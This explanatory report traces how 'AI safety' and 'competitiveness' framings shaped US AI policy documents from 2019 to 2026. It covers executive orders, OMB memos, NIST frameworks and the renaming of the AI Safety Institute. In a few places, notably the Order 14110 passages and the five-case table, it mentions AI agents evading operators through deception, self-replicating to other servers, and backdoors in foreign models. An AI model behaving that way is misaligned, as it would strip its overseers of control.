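# "AI safety" and "AI competitiveness" in US policy: what the terms mean and how they are used

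## How the United States sets AI policy, and what a policy frame is

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States consists mostly of documents issued by the president and federal agencies: executive orders, budget office memoranda, technical frameworks, contract terms and export rules. Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, such as agencies' own use of AI, but has left most of it to the executive branch. Since 2019, presidents have justified these documents in different vocabularies. One centres on "AI safety", which means preventing harm from AI systems, though people disagree about which harms the phrase covers. Another centres on competitiveness, which means the standing of the United States in AI relative to other countries, above all China. Official texts also call this "leadership" or "dominance". Both vocabularies have been used in arguments about fairness, misinformation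 and, more recently, "ideological bias" in chatbots' answers.

Officials who use different terms to describe the same mistake by an AI system can propose opposite policies as a result.

### The parts of a chatbot that policy deals with

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and answers requests in ordinary language. Federal purchasing policy defines LLMs similarly. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 (Executive Office of the President, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, 2025) covers generative models trained on "vast, diverse datasets" that respond in natural language to prompts, meaning whatever users type.

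Developers shape a model's answers at several points. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer adjusts its behaviour, often by having people rate its answers. The developer, or a company building a product on the model, can then write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in plain language. The model receives these instructions along with the user's question, but the user usually never sees them. They might cover how to answer when reliable sources conflict. Changing a system prompt takes minutes, whereas retraining a model is slow and expensive.

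A usage policy (or "acceptable use policy"), by contrast, is the document in which a developer tells customers what they may and may not do with the product, so it is addressed to people and not to the model.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The tester runs a fixed set of prompts, scores the answers by a rule and reports the result. One method for political topics is to use prompt pairs, where the tester asks for an essay in favour of a policy and another against it, then compares the two. Scoring is easy when a question has one right answer, such as the date of an election. To score an answer for slant, the tester needs some idea of what an unslanted answer would look like, and people with different political views tend to disagree about that.

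### What a frame is

In the study of political language, a frame is a way of describing an issue. In *Framing*, Robert Entman (1993) criticized social scientists for rarely defining a word they used widely, and proposed a definition that is still used. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient (noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in order to promote a particular reading. A full frame has a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though a given text may contain only some of these. Entman's example was the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Journalists picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

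To show how much wording alone can affect people's choices, Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. The experimenters then described the same options in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time only 22 percent chose the certain option. The expected number of survivors is 200 under every programme, so a difference in expected survivors can't explain the change.

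Policy frames are rarely that simple. An official who describes AI as a hazard and one who describes it as a race emphasize different facts and leave others out, rather than restating the same facts. A survey result that Entman quotes from Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock is probably a closer parallel. A majority of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question emphasized civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it emphasized public health. Entman also warned against assuming that a frame influences readers just because a researcher can find it in a text, since readers with firm views may not adopt it.

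In an invented case, a voter asks a chatbot a week before an election whether a ballot mailed on election day will count. The chatbot answers yes, but the voter's state requires ballots to arrive by election day. The voter mails the ballot on election day, it arrives late, and officials reject it.

A regulator who treats this as a safety failure starts from the harm that one person has lost a vote and thousands more may have asked the same question. The cause is an unreliable product. The model blended the rules of fifty states into a fluent answer, and the developer released it without checking how it handled questions about voting. Morally, the regulator judges that the company was careless with the public. The remedy is to test the model on election rules before release and add a system prompt that sends voters to their local election office.

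A critic who suspects bias or censorship reads the same transcript and sees the problem as a private company's hold over what voters hear. The critic looks for the cause in the developer's choices. Perhaps the people rating answers in post-training rewarded enthusiasm for postal voting, or a misinformation filter screened out pages warning about late ballots. If so, the critic considers the company dishonest for putting its politics into a tool that people take to be neutral. The critic wants the company to publish the system prompt and remove the filter, and wants the government to stop buying the model until it does.

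These remedies conflict. The regulator wants the chatbot to steer voters towards official sources, but the critic sees this as another case of a company deciding which sources citizens get to hear.

Some of the disagreement can be tested. An evaluator could ask the chatbot several hundred questions about voting rules and check whether its mistakes favour one party. If they favoured both parties about equally, that would count against the critic's account of the cause. If they mostly favoured one party, that would support the charge of slant, but it would not show that anybody intended it, since training data can produce a slant by accident. No evaluation can settle whether a company should steer voters towards official sources at all.

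The regulator and the critic also overlook some of the same questions, such as whether the state published its deadline clearly and whether a voter should rely on a chatbot for this at all. Entman saw a similar omission in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. Political leaders argued over whether to fight at once or try sanctions first, and news coverage hardly included the option of a negotiated settlement.

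A frame is strongest once it has become an accepted term. Entman takes this point from the sociologist William Gamson, who used the example of "affirmative action." When most people have accepted a phrase, a speaker who insists on a different one risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. "AI safety" and "woke AI" are both attempts to establish such a term.

### What each kind of document can compel

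An executive order is a written directive from the president, addressed mainly to federal officials. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. An order has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on authority that Congress has delegated (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). Within those limits it binds agencies, but it cannot repeal a statute or authorize the use of money that Congress has not appropriated.

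The December 2025 order on state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025) shows the limits of an executive order. President Trump wanted to stop states from enforcing AI laws that he considered excessive, but the order did not itself overturn any state law, as the law firm Taft noted in *Executive Order 14365*. Instead, he directed the Attorney General to challenge such laws in court, had the Commerce Department attach conditions to some broadband funding, and asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

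An order can also set up a voluntary arrangement. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, that section cannot be read to authorize a mandatory licence. Like the orders on state laws and on "woke AI", it ends with a standard clause under which it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. So a person who gets an unsafe or slanted answer from a federal chatbot cannot sue based on these orders alone.

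The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to carry out orders. A law journal article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), calls OMB's AI memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures that people can follow. One of these memos, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures for language models. It lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Agencies have to comply with the memo, but companies that sell nothing to the government do not.

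The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, writes voluntary technical standards and cannot require companies to follow its AI framework. A NIST document becomes binding when someone else writes it into a binding text, such as a contract. In a small example from October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, introduced a contract clause for language models. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause ties its definition of an open-source component to a NIST security publication, so a vendor who signs accepts NIST's treatment of the matter.

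Such a procurement clause is a paragraph that contracting officers put into the government's contracts, and it binds whoever signs. The government can suspend its use of the product or terminate the contract, and GSA's clause overrides conflicting terms of service. A company can avoid the clause by declining to sell to the government, and GSA's clause does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. In the order on "woke AI", Trump accepted that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private marketplace, and relied instead on the government's position as a customer. How much this affects models sold to others depends on whether developers choose to build a separate version for the government or one model for everybody.

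Sellers also have a say in the wording. PSC (2026), a trade association of federal contractors, pressed GSA to clarify the clause's scope and narrow its provisions on data ownership. GSA made changes and then issued the text as a "class deviation", an exception to its own acquisition regulation. The deviation serves as policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026). The clause took effect nearly fifteen months after Trump signed the "woke AI" order, and by then GSA had dropped most of the order's vocabulary.

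Export controls are the policy instrument that constrains private companies most directly. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or shares controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the country. Violators face fines and prison. The controls do not directly govern what a company offers to American customers, but a developer that serves customers worldwide through one online product may struggle to separate its American service from its foreign one.

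### Why a president can change most of this alone

Each president is generally free to amend or revoke any earlier executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to notify employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Obama revoked that one in 2009, all without legislation from Congress.

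AI policy has followed the same course. Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office (Lewis Brisbois, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*). Ten weeks later, OMB replaced Biden's memo on agencies' use of AI with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). NIST can rewrite its framework, and GSA can withdraw its deviation. Export controls rest on a statute, but even there the Commerce Department decides most of what needs a licence.

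Congress can nullify an executive order that rests on power it delegated, or refuse to fund it. Courts can block an agency from carrying out an unlawful order. Sometimes an order has little effect. Obama ordered a first step towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in his first week as president, but it was still open in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. New presidents don't always revoke earlier orders. Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government outlasted Biden's term, and Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" cites it and builds on it.

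A policy that a president can replace with one signature depends heavily on how that president describes the problem, so a new president can change the official vocabulary within days.

### The main documents, 2019 to 2026

A policy's title is not a reliable guide to its frame. Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also presents responsible innovation as the way for the United States to lead in AI. Trump's OMB, acting under an order about AI dominance, told agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". The 2022 Blueprint and the 2025 Action Plan are White House policy statements with no legal force of their own.

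| Document | Date | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* | 11 February 2019 | Sustain and enhance US leadership in AI research, development and deployment |
| Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* | 3 December 2020 | Promote agencies' use of AI in ways that earn public trust |
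| *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* | October 2022 | Guide the design and use of automated systems so as to protect the public's rights |
| NIST, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* | January 2023 | Help organisations manage the risks of AI and develop it in a trustworthy way |
| Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* | 30 October 2023 | Govern the development and use of AI safely and responsibly |
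| Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* | 23 January 2025 | Sustain and enhance US global AI dominance |
| *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* | July 2025 | Win the AI race |
| Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* | 23 July 2025 | Keep agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas |
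| Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* | 11 December 2025 | Sustain AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national framework |
| OMB Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* | 11 December 2025 | Guide agencies in applying Order 14319 to the models they buy |
| Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* | 2 June 2026 | Promote AI innovation and security in collaboration with the private sector |
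| GSA contract clause for language models, *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems* (title of the summer 2026 draft; numbered 552.239-7001) | Effective 19 October 2026 | Safeguard government data within language model systems |

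## What "AI safety" has meant in federal documents

Federal officials have used "AI safety" in at least four senses, often without saying which one they meant. In the broad sense, a safe system works reliably and does not discriminate. The frontier sense covers catastrophic misuse of the most capable models, such as for help with a biological weapon, and loss of human control over those models. In the consumer sense, safety means protecting the people who use AI products, especially children. The national security sense covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.

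These senses overlap. A model that helps someone grow a dangerous pathogen is a problem in both the frontier and national security senses. But an official who thinks only about national security has little reason to examine a hiring tool or a chatbot that talks to a depressed teenager. That official will also tend to look for a hostile person or government behind the danger, though a model can slip out of its operators' control without either being involved.

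### NIST's narrow definition

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the part of its risk management framework that defines terms, lists "safe" as one of seven traits of "trustworthy" AI. The other six are validity and reliability, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

NIST took its definition of "safe" from an international engineering standard, which says that a system should not, under defined conditions, endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". NIST gives the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death. It recommends precautions familiar from work on aircraft and medical devices: simulation, testing in the setting where people will use the system, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut the system down or intervene when it does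 not behave as intended. NIST covers discrimination separately, under "fair".

NIST still treated the traits as connected. It warned that addressing them one at a time would not make a system trustworthy, and gave the example that a highly secure but unfair system is undesirable. It also accepted that the traits can conflict. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are sparse. NIST left organisations to settle such trade-offs according to the values at stake.

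A year later, NIST was using "safe" more broadly. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion volume on generative AI with the same main title, describes twelve risks and matches each to the traits it threatens. It lists "safe" among the traits threatened by weapons information, advice on self-harm, disinformation, leaks of personal data and the carbon emissions from training a model. It does not list "safe" for harmful bias, which it matches to fairness and reliability, or for copyright. The volume leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems because it covers only risks with existing evidence. On weapons, it cites research finding that the language models of the time gave little help beyond what a search engine offered.

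The framework is voluntary, and NIST is now revising it after the Trump administration told it to remove several topics.

### What Biden's order combined

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title and covered all four senses. Its opening paragraph, as printed in the Federal Register, listed risks of irresponsible use, including fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weakened competition, and threats to national security. The order then set out eight principles, which included privacy, consumer protection, support for workers, and equity and civil rights.

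Most of what the order covers under "safety" belongs to the frontier and national security senses, and the broad sense comes mainly from the title and the principles. Section 4, on safety and security, deals with testing, weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and models that anybody can download. It also deals with synthetic content, meaning text, images or sound that AI has generated or substantially altered. Section 7, on civil rights, covers discrimination in hiring and housing, and section 8 covers patients, passengers and students.

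There are exceptions. Section 8 directed the Department of Health and Human Services to set up an "AI safety program" that would track clinical errors, including those that harm patients "through bias or discrimination". The order's definition of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, covers discriminatory outputs as well as misuse.

The duties differed in strength. For hiring, Biden told the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors within a year. For mortgages, he encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring lenders to check their models for disparities. For biological risk, he required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that follow a federal screening framework. The most direct demand on AI companies concerned what the order calls a "dual-use foundation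 model".

### The reporting threshold

Biden's executive order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards still met the definition, since people might remove them.

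Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make demands of industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing such models. A company had to report its training plans, who held the finished model's weights (its parameters), how it protected them from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until NIST issued guidance on those tests, the company had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over "real or virtual events" and the model's ability to replicate itself.

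Officials can't test a model before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for danger. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the reporting rules applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that rate, a cluster would pass the general threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in about seventeen minutes, though real training runs take longer because clusters never reach their theoretical maximum.

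Biden did not require companies to get approval before training or releasing a model, or to fix problems their testers found. The threshold could also miss a smaller model with dangerous capabilities and include a large harmless one, which is presumably why Commerce had to keep updating it.

### "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI

A separate OMB document, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered agencies' own use of AI. It divided the broad sense of "AI safety" into two categories. AI was "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets, and "rights-impacting" if its output served as a principal basis for decisions about a particular person's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services.

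Agencies had to follow minimum risk practices for AI that affected safety or rights, and OMB listed uses that it presumed to fall into each category. The safety list included running dams and moving vehicles, and the rights list included screening job applicants and copying someone's voice without consent. Some medical uses, such as assessing a patient's risk of suicide, appeared on both lists. OMB interpreted well-being broadly enough to cover harassment and mental health, and it counted voting systems as critical infrastructure.

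### The move to national security

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 in paragraph 2(ggg) of another order, the fifty-ninth item on a list, according to a note in the U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the text in the Federal Register.

Federal documents still cover much of the same subject matter. The federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) deals with deepfakes, evaluations, biosecurity and research into how models work internally. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce dropped "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name and announced that the renamed body would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Carvao (2025) read this as a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

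The June 2026 order on advanced AI goes further in the same direction. Trump began it by refusing to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation", according to the text in the Federal Register. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (PBS News, 2026) reports that he had postponed an earlier ceremony because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. Whether the order covers a model now depends on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities, according to the law firm McDermott's alert *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's alert *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

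Biden's order made reporting compulsory above a public threshold, a count of computing operations that any company could check for itself. Trump's order instead uses a secret test, and participation is voluntary. Testing a model's capabilities is a better way to judge danger than counting operations, but this test covers only cyber skills.

### Five cases

The table shows how five of these documents treat five cases. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video, and an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. "Not named" means the document neither lists the case nor clearly excludes it.

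| Document | Help with a pathogen | Biased hiring filter | Political deepfake | Chatbot that encourages self-harm | Agent that evades its operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, 2023 | Yes: danger to life | No: a matter of fairness | Only if it endangers people or property | Yes: danger to life and health | Yes, if it endangers people or property |
| Order 14110, 2023 | Yes: weapons and reporting rules | No: a matter of civil rights | Yes: detection and labelling | Not named; consumer protection is the nearest fit | Yes: in the definition of a dual-use model |
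| OMB memo on agencies' AI, 2024 | Yes: biological harm | No: "rights-impacting" | "Rights-impacting" if it copies a likeness; safety if it affects election integrity | Yes: mental health | Not named; depends on what the agent controls |
| NIST generative AI volume, 2024 | Yes | No: fairness and reliability | Yes: information integrity | Yes: dangerous content | Not named |
| U.S. Department of Commerce statement, 2025 | Yes: biosecurity | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

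Only the pathogen counts as a safety matter in every row, while the biased hiring filter, the standard example of the broad sense, counts in none. Even under Biden, officials who had to define "safety" put discrimination in a separate category, usually alongside safety and with its own duties.

The two "yes" answers for the agent case need qualifying. NIST's framework would cover an agent that disables a hospital's alarms, but perhaps not one that copies itself to another server and does nothing else. Biden's order would cover both, because it treats evading control as a danger in itself.

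### Whether catastrophic risk crowds out discrimination

Some researchers who study present harms think the frontier sense has done damage. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, made this argument in March 2023 in response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and overlooked harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. On this view, officials have limited time and money, and a developer has less to lose from agreeing that its product might one day be dangerously powerful than from an investigation into which job applicants its software rejected last year.

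Order 14110 gives this argument some support, because it required companies to report on biological weapons and self-replication but addressed discrimination against job applicants through guidance. However, federal law already prohibited employment discrimination, whether or not an employer used software, and no equivalent law required a company to disclose that its model could help design a pathogen. The order may have created new reporting duties for those risks simply because existing law covered them least.

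OMB's memo offers better evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union called the range of uses that OMB presumed to affect rights and safety "appropriately broad", but complained that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement significantly undercut the protections. In those areas, a biased system can put someone in prison. Here a security rationale did weaken protection against discrimination, but the rationale was ordinary national security, not fear of runaway AI.

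People who give priority to catastrophic risk reply that the size of a harm matters as well as its likelihood. NIST defines risk as a combination of the two. A regulator can discover a biased hiring tool, correct it and compensate the applicants, but an engineered pandemic leaves much less room for learning from mistakes. They also deny that worrying more about catastrophe means worrying less about other harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with about 10,800 participants, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This is fairly good evidence about public opinion, but much weaker evidence about officials, who have to divide a fixed budget.

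### Whether "safety" brings in social policy

Conservative critics have the opposite complaint. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The fuller argument is that "safety" has the authority of engineering and hardly anyone opposes it, so an official who places disputed subjects like equity, collective bargaining and climate policy under "safe, secure, and trustworthy" can present a political choice as a technical requirement.

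Biden's principles call for workers to have a say through collective bargaining, and OMB advised agencies to consider carbon emissions when buying computationally intensive AI services. Industry critics argue that a company can test whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent, but can't tell when it has finished testing for "safety" if the word also covers emissions and the tone of public debate.

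Defenders reply that much of the supposed social policy is existing law. Biden's hiring provision, for example, concerns discrimination that Congress prohibited long ago. They also regard bias as partly a technical fault, and consider a hiring filter that rejects qualified applicants because of such a fault defective whatever one's politics. NIST describes forms of bias that arise without prejudice, for example when a developer trains a model on an unrepresentative sample.

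This works for the hiring filter but not for collective bargaining, and it covers only some disparities between groups. In a footnote to the generative AI volume, NIST acknowledged that people can disagree about when a disparity is a harm because they compare it with different baselines. NIST therefore chose examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without AI.

Other defenders want one broad term on principle. Vice President Kamala Harris made their case in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of an international summit in Britain devoted largely to frontier risks. She asked whether a faulty algorithm that cuts an elderly man off from his health plan is not "existential for him", and called for action on the full spectrum of AI risk. A broad term also has a practical basis, because the same red team can test a model for weapons knowledge and for discriminatory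 answers. The distinction between safety and discrimination nearly disappears in a hospital, where doctors will call it a patient safety problem if a diagnostic tool misses more tumours in one group of patients than in another.

However, one rule can't cover every harm grouped under "AI safety." A hiring filter can discriminate while using a minute fraction of 10²⁶ operations, so regulators can't identify it with a threshold based on computing power. Grouping these harms together also carries a political risk. When Trump revoked order 14110, he removed the reporting rules on biological weapons along with the equity provisions, and his administration took more than sixteen months to establish even a voluntary substitute for part of them.

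In an April 2025 memo on agencies' own use of AI, Trump's Executive Office of the President merged "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" uses into a single broad category, "high-impact AI", dropping the word "safety" from the label. It also told agencies to maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy".

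## From AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation: what the new name changed

NIST began removing "AI safety" from its research paperwork three months before the Commerce Department removed it from the name of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Biden administration set up the institute within NIST in late 2023 to work out how to test advanced models, and recruited a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations to help. Will Knight's March 2025 WIRED article, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful AI Models*, reported that NIST had sent the consortium's members a revised research agreement.

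The earlier version listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted from members. The revision dropped all three and asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also cut passages about correcting discriminatory behaviour in models, tracing where content came from and labelling AI-generated material.

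Much of the new wording came from the White House. Trump called for AI free from ideological bias in his January 2025 order, and the Executive Office of the President repeated the phrases about human flourishing and economic competitiveness in its April memo on agencies' use of AI. That same month, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners, and raised questions about how Republican priorities could shape NIST's evaluations.

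The agreement shows which subjects officials wanted NIST's partners to stop emphasising. It reveals much less about the research itself, because it sets out what members should contribute and doesn't cancel any project. Outsiders also can't compare the consortium's work before and after, because NIST had not shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

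### What the Commerce Department kept, dropped and added

The AI Safety Institute published its first draft guidance for developers in July 2024. In August, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, as NIST explained in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

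The institute's future looked doubtful in February 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported fears that layoffs would gut it. Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing, and in June he kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table compares the duties listed in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* with the earlier work of the institute and its consortium.

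| Task | Before | June 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Kept |
| Cyber and biological testing | Published tests in late 2024 | Kept, and chemical weapons named too |
| Guidance and voluntary standards | Draft guidance from July 2024 | Kept, with the emphasis on security |
| Work with defence and intelligence agencies | Joint task force from November 2024 | Kept |
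| Discriminatory behaviour in models | In the consortium's agreement until March 2025 | Not mentioned |
| Content provenance and labelling | In the consortium's agreement until March 2025 | Not mentioned |
| Foreign AI systems | No equivalent in the 2024 agreements | Added: assess their capabilities, their adoption and any hidden "backdoors" |
| Other countries' policies | Cooperation with foreign safety institutes | Added: guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology abroad |

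CAISI has since used its new authority over foreign systems to test Chinese models, partly for political slant.

Lutnick explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This is an odd description of the institute, which had no power to regulate and whose agreements were voluntary. The complaint fits Biden's reporting rule better, because that rule rested on a national defence statute. Lutnick then made national security the standard that CAISI would apply.

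FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the body's primary role was "more or less the same". Carvao disagreed a month later, describing a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. Both were judging from an announcement. The institute's earlier test reports support FedScoop's conclusion on one point. In 2024, the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyberattacks, software development and how well its safeguards held up, but not on whether it discriminated. So the Commerce Department's list of "demonstrable risks" is close to what government testers were already examining, and most of what disappeared had been the consortium's responsibility.

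The British government was more open about what it was dropping when it renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Fortune, it said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and AI-fuelled disinformation. The Commerce Department left those subjects out without explicitly forbidding CAISI to study them.

### The consortium starts again

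On 29 May 2026 NIST also took "safety" out of the consortium's name, making it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST told The National and other outlets that the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption. The consortium had by then grown from about 200 members to about 280.

NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* list six task groups:

- The first will write "zero drafts", which are early versions of standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its purpose. NIST will pass them to the private bodies that set standards.
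- The second will build tools for annotating AI risks, for use in an existing NIST programme that assesses AI's risks and impacts.
- The third will look for gaps in the science of evaluation.
- The fourth, called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, or BENGAL, will work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.
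- The fifth will design standard templates for documenting datasets, models and tests.
- The sixth will share methods for measuring chemical and biological risks.

Two of the old subjects are still on this list, though BENGAL's stated goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Misleading an analyst is a different problem from misleading voters or turning down qualified job applicants, even if some of the same techniques would help with both. None of the six groups is devoted to synthetic content, which had its own working group in the original consortium.

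NIST says it is "restarting" the chemical and biological group, and in July it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. So the consortium had largely stopped work for a time, both on weapons research, which the new administration wanted, and on subjects it didn't want. Reorganisation or lack of attention probably explains some of the lost work better than hostility to "safety" does.

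Members have also accepted limits on what they say. They may describe the consortium publicly only with a statement NIST has written, which refers to "innovative and secure" AI, and they must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. They may repost NIST's announcements freely.

### Federal agencies' own AI

OMB's two memos on how agencies use AI, M-24-10 (March 2024) and M-25-21 (April 2025), allow a firmer comparison because both texts are public. Sorelle Friedler and Andrew Selbst compared them in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* and found more continuity than they expected.

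Under either memo, an agency that wants to use AI for something consequential, such as assessing a veteran's risk of suicide, must test the system before using it, monitor it afterwards, and train the people who operate it. Where appropriate, it should also consider public feedback. Each agency's chief AI officer oversees compliance and can waive requirements, and the agency publishes an inventory of its AI uses. An agency must stop using any system that doesn't meet the minimum practices. In the Trump memo, the Executive Office of the President wrote that an agency that can't properly reduce the risks "must cease the use of the AI".

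Trump's OMB did change the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The list no longer includes protecting elections and voting infrastructure, or a range of educational uses such as detecting cheating, influencing admissions, monitoring students online and recommending discipline. The general definition of high-impact AI still covers access to education, so an agency could decide that an admissions tool qualifies, but it no longer has to presume so.

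Friedler and Selbst also found that bias and equity had become lower priorities. Biden's OMB told agencies to assess how a rights-impacting system affected equity and fairness. Trump's OMB tells them to mitigate "unlawful discrimination", which doesn't cover disparities that are legal.

Friedler has some stake in the conclusion that the 2024 memo's structure survived, because she worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and contributed to the memo. But anyone can check the stop-use rule in the text.

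The guidance probably survived in large part because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance of this kind. Trump's officials could rewrite the memo, but they had to have one. No similar law required the government to maintain AISI.

### Government testing grows in 2026

The Trump administration became much more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. The White House had set out to free AI from government constraints, but by May it was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

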